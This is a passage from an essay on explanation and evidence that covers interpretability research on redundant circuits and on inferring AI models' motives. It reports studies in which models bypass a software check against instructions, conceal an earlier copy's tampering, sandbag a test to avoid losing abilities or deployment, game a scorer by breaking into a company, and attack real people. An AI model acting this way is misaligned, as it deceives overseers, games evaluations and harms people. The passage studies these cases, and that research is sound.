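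Others hold that only the logical relation between hypothesis and evidence matters. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes it stronger. Howson agreed. For example, the probability that an evasive agent would produce the transcript doesn't depend on when someone first thought of evasion as an explanation.

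Most philosophers now take the middle position that prediction matters only as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Dellsén adds that accommodation has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has already announced a hypothesis may be tempted to manipulate the data to fit it, which can't happen if the data were collected before the hypothesis existed.

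The middle position seems right, and it matters most when the likelihoods are judgements. Keynes's point holds for the true probability of the transcript under evasion, but the investigator has only an estimate, which they may have adjusted after reading what the agent did. One precaution is to give a colleague the transcript without the closing summary and ask how likely the agent was to mention the deletion under each explanation. If the colleague answers 0.60 for zeal and 0.10 for evasion, the summary favours zeal by a factor of 6, as in the original calculation, but nobody can suspect the colleague of choosing 0.10 to suit the answer.

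### How biologists reply

Biologists who defend adaptive explanations say that inventing stories is a normal first step in science, and that the only fault is accepting them without enough evidence. An explanation invented after the fact can still have consequences that nobody has checked. Gould and Lewontin themselves retell a story about the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who decided that the ridges on our fingertips protect the openings of the sweat glands. He assumed that the openings lay in the valleys between the ridges. Francis Galton called the argument beautiful but pointed out that the openings run along the tops of the ridges.

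Evidence is sometimes sparse through no fault of the researchers. Smith (2016), in *Explanations for adaptations, just‐so stories, and limitations on evidence in evolutionary biology*, lists ten difficulties in explaining how a trait arose in the distant past. Researchers can't watch the animals or count their offspring, and can do few relevant experiments. Fossils preserve only some of the hard parts of the body. Researchers also have to assume that the trait was an adaptation. Rival explanations accumulate under these conditions. *How scientists perceive the evolutionary origin of human traits* reports that people have explained upright walking as a way of seeing over tall grass, reaching low branches, keeping cool, travelling efficiently and freeing the hands, among other things.

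Some biologists go further and defend explanations that nobody will ever test directly. In a reply to a reviewer, *Origin of phagotrophic eukaryotes as social cheaters in microbial biofilms* argues that people shouldn't stop thinking about past events merely because direct evidence will never turn up. It cites Ernst Mayr's view that historical biologists construct a narrative and then test how well it explains things. This is a good reason to keep proposing such narratives but a weaker reason to believe them, because a biologist can keep adjusting a narrative until it explains everything.

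### Rejection, suspended judgement or lower confidence

The critique doesn't justify rejecting an explanation as false. Confusion, zeal and evasion are untested explanations of why the agent deleted the script, but one of them may be correct, and rejecting all three would then mean rejecting the correct one.

Suspending judgement is reasonable when people would have found an equally convincing explanation whatever the truth was. This applies to the colleague's fixed aim, to any motive that someone keeps revising to fit new facts, and to a saliency map that looks the same after a researcher randomises the network.

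For the three original explanations, lower confidence seems more appropriate. They differ in how probable they make the facts in the transcript. The critique gives a reason to distrust the investigator's estimates of those differences, but no reason to think the differences are zero. Zeal ends up 2.6 times as probable as confusion and 6.3 times as probable as evasion. If the priors are sound, confusion would rank above zeal only if hindsight had inflated the likelihood ratio of zeal to confusion by more than a factor of 2.6. That is quite possible when the ratio depends on several guesses. Hindsight is less likely to have inflated the ratio of zeal to evasion by more than a factor of 6.3, though someone determined to defend evasion could probably produce a distortion that large.

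An investigator who distrusts the estimates enough to ignore the transcript is left with the priors, which are not neutral. They put confusion first at 0.60 and evasion last at 0.05. The developer still has to decide whether to guard against evasive agents, and would be using a probability of evasion half as high as the estimate based on the transcript.

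## The view that several explanations can be equally correct

People who compare likelihoods, compute posteriors, weigh virtues or suspend judgement usually assume that one explanation is correct, even if nobody can tell which. Pluralists think this assumption is sometimes false. Two explanations may tie because the question has more than one correct answer, in which case more data would not break the tie and there is no correct ranking to find.

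Few people dispute that explanations can all be correct when they answer different questions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are a harder case, because they posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* cites this pair when discussing a similar problem in neural networks, where explanations that answer the same question contradict each other but pass every test researchers set.

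### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

To explain a network's computation, researchers have to identify the algorithm it runs and the part of the network that runs it. Some first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Others start with an algorithm and search for neurons that carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies on networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

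Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, meaning its output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output had to match the neuron's activity. They found 45,543 consistent sets of readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

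For the other strategy, the researchers used a swapping test. They took neurons thought to hold the result of an intermediate step in an algorithm, recorded their values on one input, then ran the network on another input with those neurons forced to the recorded values. If the explanation is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

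They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the researchers skipped the circuits that used most of the network.

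Changes to training made less difference:

- Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the decline stopped at about four gates.
- Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed and did not reduce the number of circuits.
- Noisy training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.
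- Showing some inputs more often than others increased both the number of circuits and the total number of interpretations.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports similar results, also from small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider layers and simpler tasks each produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly correlated with having a unique circuit. Both studies suggest that redundancy grows when a network has more capacity than its task requires.

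There is less evidence about larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers. But those last few layers had only three neurons each, so the search was again limited to a tiny network, in this case one that was part of a larger network.

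### What the rival explanations disagree about

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. The same paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. One neuron in that circuit has three levels of activity, the lowest when both inputs are on, the middle when neither is, and the highest when exactly one is. If the researcher counts only the lowest level as "off", the neuron signals "not both". If the middle level also counts as "off", it signals "exactly one". Unless later neurons respond to only one of these distinctions, it is hard to see what fact about the network could make either choice correct.

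An experiment could settle other disagreements. With the line in the lower position, the same neuron can be read either as copying an earlier neuron that signals "not both", or as an OR gate that combines this earlier neuron with another that signals "neither". The two readings imply different outputs only if "neither" is on while "not both" is off, and no input produces that combination. A researcher could create this combination by taking the two neurons' activations from separate runs, and would then see which reading was right.

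Two of the algorithms that passed the swapping test in this network are "at least one input is on, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are on or neither is". They are logically equivalent and occupy the same neurons with "on" and "off" relabelled, so a sceptic could fairly count them as one explanation. That objection doesn't apply to every explanation that passed, because two different neurons each passed as the location of the "at least one" step. Those explanations differ in where the computation happens, which suggests that the network performs part of the computation twice.

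### Redundant pathways in language models

Much of the research on redundancy in language models uses a single task, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, certain attention heads, which are components that move information between words, supply the name. When researchers disable these heads, backup heads contribute more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists this backup behaviour among the reasons to doubt that a circuit is unique.

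The same paper describes how redundancy can make two reasonable tests disagree. Noising means damaging one component at a time in a run that works, and denoising means repairing one component at a time in a run that fails. If the behaviour needs two components, noising finds both, because losing either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising finds neither, because repairing one isn't enough. If either component is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

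Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and the search still found good circuits after they removed any one of the three. They conclude that redundancy is part of how the model normally works, whereas backup heads become important only after damage.

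Their own figures give some reason for caution. When they kept only the connections outside the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Nearly all of the second circuit remained, so if it were an independent pathway, the model should have been able to do the task. The 96 shared connections may be important, or the rest of the network may interfere once the first circuit is gone. Either way, the intact model may not rely on a set of connections that can do the task alone.

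In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternatives inside one group of neurons. Three small language models answered questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had on the one-step question, whose answer is Simba. This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

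Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In some cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of 13 where it had been surer. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less sure and surer after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. Still, it seems that these models don't always have several sufficient groups, and researchers can test for them case by case.

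### When two analysts disagree

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same tool would file the same account. The study used GPT-2 and the name task, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

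- the method for finding the circuit
- the way of switching off everything else
- the altered sentences used for comparison
- the measure of how well a circuit performs
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

All the options came from published software. One method for finding circuits crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of those, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers produce the behaviour and how many components are involved.

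Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, the rate would have been about 89% if all had been equally common. The most common statement, from 41.1% of analyses, was that a widely distributed set of components in the early layers produces the behaviour. The next, from 28.5%, was that a few components in the late layers produce it. The choice of performance measure had the most influence, but requiring every analysis to use the same measure only reduced the rate of disagreement to 59.4%.

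Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. The rate for random circuits of matching sizes was 38.2%, so the method does find something real, but analysts would still disagree about the layers more than a quarter of the time.

An obvious objection is that the circuits might be different samples of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. Mahale's answer was to check whether the circuits got the same sentences right. A pair of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. But two circuits that are each right about half the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

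kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The circuits scored 0.015, so they were not interchangeable.

This answers the objection but weakens the case for pluralism. The smallest circuits got only about 51% of sentences right, and circuits with ten connections supplied a third of the statements. A circuit that does little better than guessing is a poor explanation of a model that can do the task. The study therefore shows that accepted methods produce conflicting explanations, but not that these explanations are equally correct. It also covers only one model and one task.

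Deciding whether two explanations conflict requires a standard for when they are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can test for this without stating the algorithm. They make variants of a network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. If a second network works in the same way, its internal representations should be about as similar to the first network's as a variant's are. The test gives a score from 0, when the networks can always be told apart by these similarities, to 1, when the similarities don't help at all.

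Sun and Toneva built networks that used six known algorithms, four that sorted and two that counted, to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score seems to reflect degrees of difference. On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

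The test could shorten a list of rival explanations by merging those that differ only in detail. But before making the variants, a researcher has to know which parts of the network lie outside its circuit, and there is no single answer to that question if several circuits fit equally well.

### Fixing the question first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for the pragmatic position that a network has no single correct explanation independent of someone's purpose. As in the paper's definition of identifiability, the researcher first fixes the queries an explanation has to answer, the admissible explanations and the error measure. Once these are fixed, which explanation has the lowest average error depends on the network, not on the researcher's preferences. The queries may concern ordinary behaviour or the effects of interventions, and some may be given more weight than others.

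Many existing methods fit this scheme. In the swapping test, for example, the queries are all possible swaps, the admissible explanations are ways of placing an algorithm in the network, and each wrong prediction counts as one error.

A hypothetical network outputs "yes" when its input is on. It has a left and a right pathway, and either one is enough to produce that output. The table shows what the network does when the input is on, and what three explanations predict.

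| Query | Network | "Left pathway only" | "Right pathway only" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Left switched off | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Right switched off | yes | yes | no | yes |

Suppose that only "left pathway only" and "right pathway only" are admissible. If the researcher asks only what the intact network does, the two explanations tie with no errors. Adding a query about switching off the left pathway breaks the tie in favour of "right pathway only". Adding a query about switching off the right pathway makes them tie again, because each is now wrong on one of the three queries. If the researcher then admits "either is enough", it beats both with no errors.

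The choice of error measure can also break a tie. Suppose the network outputs a number, and anything above 0.5 counts as yes. The output is 1 when the network is intact, 0.9 with the left pathway off and 0.6 with the right pathway off. If the researcher counts wrong answers, "left pathway only" and "right pathway only" still tie. If the researcher measures the distance from the correct number instead, "left pathway only" has an average error of 0.43 and "right pathway only" has 0.23, because the right pathway contributes more. "Either is enough" still has the lowest error, at 0.17.

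Yavuz reports a case in which two queries about the same neurons give different impressions. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activity with values recorded on other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons matter to the answer, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular country. A researcher who had only tried setting them to zero could easily have concluded that they store the capital.

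A researcher may choose the queries that suit a favourite explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* admits that its scheme can't prevent this and asks researchers to report their choices. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that an explanation that serves a purpose today may fail when conditions change. They want researchers to state which interventions a claim depends on and which explanations those interventions can't distinguish. For example, an experiment may show that changing some activations makes a model refuse requests more often. This supports a claim about those activations under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that they are the only mechanism of refusal.

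### The realist reply

Realists hold that a network runs one computation and that an explanation is correct only if it describes that computation. A network does run one computation in the sense that its weights and input determine every step, apart from any random choice of output words. But a record of every step is too detailed to explain much, so the dispute is about whether only one simplified description is correct.

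Redundancy gives pluralists less support than it seems to. In the example with two pathways, "left only" and "right only" tied because both omitted the network's redundancy, which "either is enough" described. In the dispute over networks that combine reorderings of five objects, a third account similarly included what two conflicting accounts had got right about individual neurons. A realist can reasonably suspect that other ties also come from incomplete explanations.

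Realists can also ask for stricter tests. An explanation can pass the swapping test without covering the whole network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring it to account for every internal state and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. A circuit could then not ignore a second pathway that performs the same function. They do not show that this rule would leave only one explanation, and in their experiments, preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one.

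Pragmatists reply that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats identifiability as a precondition for realist claims, without denying that there is a true algorithm to find. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by sight or weight, but a magnet can distinguish them. Pragmatists can take this to show that what people can identify depends on their tools, while realists can point out that one filing was magnetised before anyone tested it.

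In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas suggests reducing the number of possible explanations before anyone has to choose between them. Developers usually train models only to produce good outputs, which leaves the internal structure largely arbitrary. Extra constraints during training, such as making the output change smoothly with the input, might make that structure more definite. No one yet knows which constraints would work, and they can't help with a model that already exists.

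On balance, the realists seem right about most of the ties in these experiments. Many would probably break if researchers asked more questions or considered more complete explanations. Pluralism is more convincing where the explanations differ only in notation or in where a researcher draws the line between "on" and "off".

### Motives

All these experiments concern explanations of computation, meaning circuits, algorithms and where they are located. None tested explanations that cite what a model wanted or believed, so the large number of explanations found for XOR networks doesn't imply that every action has thousands of equally good motives.

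Pluralism applies to some explanations of motive. Suppose an agent values both speed and the log, and only the ratio between those two values affects what it does and computes. Then accounts that assign different values in the same ratio are equally correct.

Confusion, zeal and evasion are different, because reruns with small changes to the task could have separated them. Those reruns are definite queries even though nobody can now carry them out. One of the three explanations may well be better than the others on those queries, but nobody knows which. An investigator who considered only queries about the surviving transcript would find zeal and evasion almost tied, but should not conclude that both are correct. The developer wants to know what similar agents will do next, and zeal and evasion predict different things.

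## Whether evidence has a definite probability under a motive described in words

In the archived incident, the investigator gave an evasive agent a 0.10 chance of mentioning the deletion in its summary. Halving or doubling this invented figure changes whether the transcript favours zeal or evasion. Anyone who applies the law of likelihood or Bayes' rule to a real incident needs similar figures, and it isn't obvious how to get them.

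*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a LessWrong essay, argues that people can state a likelihood only if they understand the hypothesis well enough to work out what else would happen if it were true. This is easy for a known disease, because doctors have seen many patients with it, but nobody has a similar collection of agents known to be evasive.

Researchers can at least measure how often a model does something and how the rate changes with its situation. In 2026, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, investigated several models this way in their paper *Model Incrimination*. They get hypotheses from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and test them by changing the prompt or the files the model sees. They have no independent record of the true motive, so they look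 for agreement between separate experiments.

Such an experiment gives the probability that a model with an unknown motive will act a certain way in a certain situation. To get a likelihood from it, the researcher must assume how a model with each motive would respond to the change.

### Why Kimi K2.5 warned investors

In one experiment, researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve an email seeking investment in a company based in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client used its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never when the researchers replaced the surveillance with something mundane.

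The model's reasoning mentioned ethics, the law, the investors' interests and the lack of human supervision. The researchers changed the situation to test each of these:

| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| No mention of an unsupervised workflow | 51% |
| Review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review says the operations are legal | 56% |
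| Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

Singh and Kroiz conclude that ethical concern was the main motive and that several others contributed. But the effect of each factor depended on which others were present. In the original situation, warnings were only 1.1 times as common with Myanmar as with Sweden, a difference that could easily be chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons to warn, the rates were 19% with Myanmar and 3% with Sweden, about a sixfold difference. Someone who had tested the country's effect only in the original situation would have concluded that it didn't matter.

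The recipient mattered even more. With the surveillance unchanged, the model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a potential buyer in 56%, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and the company's landlords in 11%. The researchers infer that the model's main motive was to protect people whose money was at stake, since a model motivated only by the surveillance would have warned the recipients at more similar rates.

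These results show why the probability of a warning, given that the model has ethical concerns, has no single value. Even for this one model, it could be anything from 0.11 to 0.88 depending on who receives the email. An investigator who has the email can look up the recipient, but other relevant details may be missing from the record, or nobody may have thought to check them.

The model's own explanations do not settle what its motives are either. When it had to justify its edits, it cited investor protection in every run with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical content had the largest effect. When the researchers made it rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which fits the experimental results better.

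### A shortcut and a missing cover-up

In another study, the same team examined Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors.

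The model's reasoning often mentioned how much work the errors would take to fix. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it had wrongly believed that it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked what someone in its position should do, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model has a genuine disposition towards actions that take less effort.

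It was harder to determine whether the model knew the user would disapprove. The researchers reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide the shortcut. They let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and checked whether it chose a narrower review after taking a shortcut than after fixing the errors. They found no difference.

They concluded little from finding no difference, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or known that it was disobeying but been unwilling to hide it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that at least one of these would stop a knowingly disobedient model from ever choosing the narrower review. The probability of finding no difference is then at least 0.5 even if the model knew, so the result can favour ignorance over knowledge by at most a factor of 2. Repeating the same test would not raise that limit, but a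 different test that fails in different ways might.

### Why o3 did badly on a test

When a prediction comes true, the researcher still has to ask what the experiment changed. In another of the team's experiments, DeepSeek's R1 model found a note from an earlier copy of itself while taking part in an evaluation. The note said that the copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead.

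R1's motive appears to have been consistency with its earlier self, but it might simply have been more inclined to believe a note from itself. Having thought of this possibility, Singh and Kroiz could test it by checking how often R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note. The rates were similar, 12.2% when the note came from the earlier copy and 16.6% when it came from the developer, so greater trust is unlikely to explain the difference.

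Researchers disagree about what an edit changed in an experiment on OpenAI's o3. The model took an arithmetic test and could read documentation saying that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have its arithmetic knowledge removed. It sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It may have wanted to be deployed or to keep its abilities, or it may have mistaken the documentation for a hint that the user wanted a low score. Such confusion is worth taking seriously because the same team lists ten cases where worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation.

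*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, had concluded that its sandbagging was at least partly an attempt to avoid such consequences. Singh and Kroiz's team objected that confusion could explain the main findings just as well:

| Finding | If o3 was confused | If o3 wanted to be deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging faded as instructions against it became more explicit | Clearer instructions outweighed the misleading hint | Obedience outweighed the wish |
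| o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened deployment, but not when it had unrelated consequences | Only that threat conflicted with a prompt saying that the test was to see whether o3 could be deployed | Only that threat gave o3 something to lose |

The earlier study also reported that when o3 graded its own transcripts, it judged that nobody would believe it had been confused. The objectors replied that o3's conclusions as a grader may not reflect what it was thinking during the test. If so, these findings do little to distinguish the two explanations.

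The objectors then proposed removing the mention of deployment from the prompt, which should separate the two explanations. The documentation would have nothing to contradict, so a confused model should have less reason to sandbag, while a model that wanted to be deployed would still have something to lose. A co-author of the earlier study found that the team had already run this variant. With a minimal prompt, the threat lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be chance. Unrelated consequences, such as a change to a spreadsheet or to European regulation, had no significant effect with any of seven prompts. The objectors accepted that this answered their point about the prompt.

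The new data favour the view that o3 wanted, at least in part, to avoid the consequences. The documentation alone could still have looked like a hint that the user wanted a low score, but anyone who thinks o3 was confused would have to explain why it saw no such hint when the consequences were unrelated. "A wish to be deployed" may be the wrong description. With another prompt that didn't mention deployment, o3's accuracy fell by 14.4 points under the threat of losing knowledge and by 5.1 points under the threat of not being deployed. Both effects were statistically significant, though the difference between them may not be. If the difference is real, o3 cared more about keeping its abilities than about being deployed.

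The two sides still disagreed about a different result. Singh and Kroiz's team had edited the test in two ways meant to remove the confusion without telling the model not to sandbag. In one, they deleted the prompt's line about deployment, lengthened the documentation, and added a comment saying that models should ignore the section on consequences. In the other, they left the threat visible but put it in a change log, with a note saying that models weren't supposed to see it. The model stopped sandbagging in both cases.

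The team considered this result good evidence of confusion. The co-author of the earlier study considered it no evidence, because some combination of edits will make almost any misbehaviour disappear. Both sides knew the result but disagreed about how probable it was if o3 wanted to be deployed. Suppose its probability is 0.9 if o3 was confused. If its probability is 0.1 if o3 wanted to be deployed, the result favours confusion by a factor of 9, but if that probability is 0.8, the factor is only about 1.1.

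The team's case is stronger because they developed the edits on R1 and then applied them to o3 without further adjustment. If they had tried dozens of edits on o3, one would probably have worked whatever o3's motive. But they admit that o3 may have read the comment in the first edit as an instruction not to sandbag. They also withdrew their statement that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, saying that the evidence was consistent with confusion but far from conclusive. The earlier study claimed only that a wish to avoid the consequences explained some of the sandbagging, so both confusion and that wish may have contributed.

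### Motives read from the record

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *AI Safety* (2026), investigators had a record of more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of which had taken part in the attack.

*Deviant Machines* (2026) describes three accounts of the agents' motives. Hugging Face's forensic investigation suggested that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had most often joined because they were curious about how the test was scored and hoped to trick the scorer. OpenAI reported that most of them already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scorer also checked whether they had used the intended method.

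OpenAI's finding is much less probable if the agents wanted the solutions than if they wanted to understand or satisfy the scorer, because an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. This comparison doesn't require exact probabilities. The finding does little to separate METR's account from OpenAI's, because curiosity about the scorer and fear of failing would both lead agents to investigate the scorer. The hundreds of agents may also have had different motives, which METR's phrase "most often" allows for.

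Much of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote while they worked, which may not reflect their reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute examined this problem after a separate incident in July, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking, and described them in its reasoning as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether this was an honest mistake or motivated reasoning, in which the model accepted a bad argument because it permitted the attack. In either case, the model would probably write that the people were simulated, so the statement does little to distinguish the two explanations.

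The researchers therefore reran the incident in a simulation, adding to the model's notes evidence that its target was a real person. After an average of about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was outside the test's scope. But it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

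An honestly mistaken model should have stopped once it knew the truth, so these results favour motivated reasoning. The argument assumes that the model's answers to direct questions show what it believed while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long tasks. The model often attacked without considering the harm at all, which is better explained by a failure to think about the question than by a biased answer.

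The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm real people, six of the seven models they tested often attacked despite saying that it would. When they asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models. The reruns were also simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these results because it suspected a simulation too often.

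### Ranges, orderings and better definitions

An investigator can respond to these difficulties by giving ranges instead of single figures. In the archived incident, the transcript favours zeal over confusion by a factor of 4.5, the product of one likelihood ratio for each of the three facts. If each ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the product lies between 1.3 and 15, so the transcript still favours zeal. The ratio of evasion to zeal lies between 0.3 and 3.8, so the investigator can't say which of the two the transcript favours.

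But if each ratio could be wrong by more than a factor of about 1.65, the ranking of zeal and confusion is also in doubt. Errors that large are plausible, given that Kimi K2.5's rate of warnings varied by a factor of 8 when only the recipient changed. Ranges show the uncertainty, but someone still has to judge how wide they should be.

It is easier to say which of two explanations makes a fact more probable than to say by how much. The ordering is often enough for a single observation, as it was for the agents that already had the answer, but it usually isn't enough when an investigator has to combine facts that favour different explanations. In the archived incident, the deletion and the untouched files are most probable under evasion and least probable under confusion, while the reverse is true of the mention in the summary. Every pair of explanations therefore has evidence on both sides,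 and an investigator who knows only the orderings can't rank any of them. Rough impressions also make it easier to count the same evidence twice, as *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* warns.

A third reply is to define a motive by what it predicts across situations. For example, "Kimi K2.5 has ethical concerns" predicts little about whom the model will warn, but "Kimi K2.5 is more likely to warn people whose money is at stake" predicts that it will warn a bank about to lend to the company more often than a supplier that has already been paid. A researcher can test this prediction and, after measuring enough warning rates, estimate the probability of a warning in a similar situation.

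Such a definition, however, starts to resemble a summary of the data, and it becomes a just-so story if the researcher adjusts it whenever a prediction fails. It also may not describe the model's own goals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that when training or the prompt already supplies an objective that explains the behaviour, the behaviour isn't evidence that the model has a further objective of its own. Whether the objective is the model's own may not matter much to a developer who mainly wants to predict what similar models will do.

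This third reply seems the best, because it supplies the probabilities that ranges and orderings are meant to describe. The deletion has no definite probability under "It did not want to be logged", but it does under "It deletes loggers in about half of the tasks where it can, whether or not this saves time". To use the second description, an investigator needs evidence that agents of this kind exist and behave this regularly.

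### Two models that act alike

Singh and Kroiz's team has proposed a test that could supply some of this evidence. Researchers create two models that take the same bad action, one because it is misaligned and the other by mistake. Investigators who don't know which is which examine both and write a report on each. A good method should produce reports that convince an independent judge, such as another language model, that the first model is misaligned and the second is not.

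The team tried a rough version in which an agent has to repay a friend. One model has a secret instruction to send the money to an account whose address differs from the friend's by a single letter. The other model does only the ordinary task, but the team later replaces the friend's address with the altered one throughout its record. Both records show a payment to the same address, although only one model was instructed to divert the money.

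With many such pairs, researchers could estimate likelihood ratios by counting. Suppose 40 of 50 misaligned models choose a narrow review of their work, and 10 of 50 mistaken models do. The choice then favours misalignment by a factor of 4 for models like these. Researchers could also check whether the investigators are right about 80% of the time when they claim to be 80% sure. The test would not provide priors, because the researchers decide how many of the models are misaligned.

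A more serious limitation is that researchers have to plant the motives. A secret instruction may show up more clearly in a model's reasoning than a disposition that emerged in training, so a method that detects the first could miss the second. The choice of situations matters too. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends situations in which several motives remain plausible and the behaviour isn't an obvious result of training. These are good practice for difficult cases, but the rates measured in them may not apply to ordinary incidents.

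For the archived incident, researchers could build confused, zealous and evasive agents and give each the same task of speeding up the build. To check the figure of 0.10, they would take the runs in which an evasive agent deleted the script and left the other files alone, and count how often it mentioned the deletion. By the investigator's estimates, 40% of an evasive agent's runs would qualify but only 1% of a confused agent's, so collecting 100 qualifying runs from a confused agent would be possible but would take about 10,000 attempts. The researchers would still have to judge whether the agents they built resembled the one the developer retired.

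## Whether simpler explanations of trained networks are more likely to be true

Explanations can have equal likelihoods even when the likelihoods are exact, and their ranking then depends on their priors. Investigators with no record of similar cases usually give the simpler explanation a higher prior. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is separate from the Bayesian penalty for flexibility.

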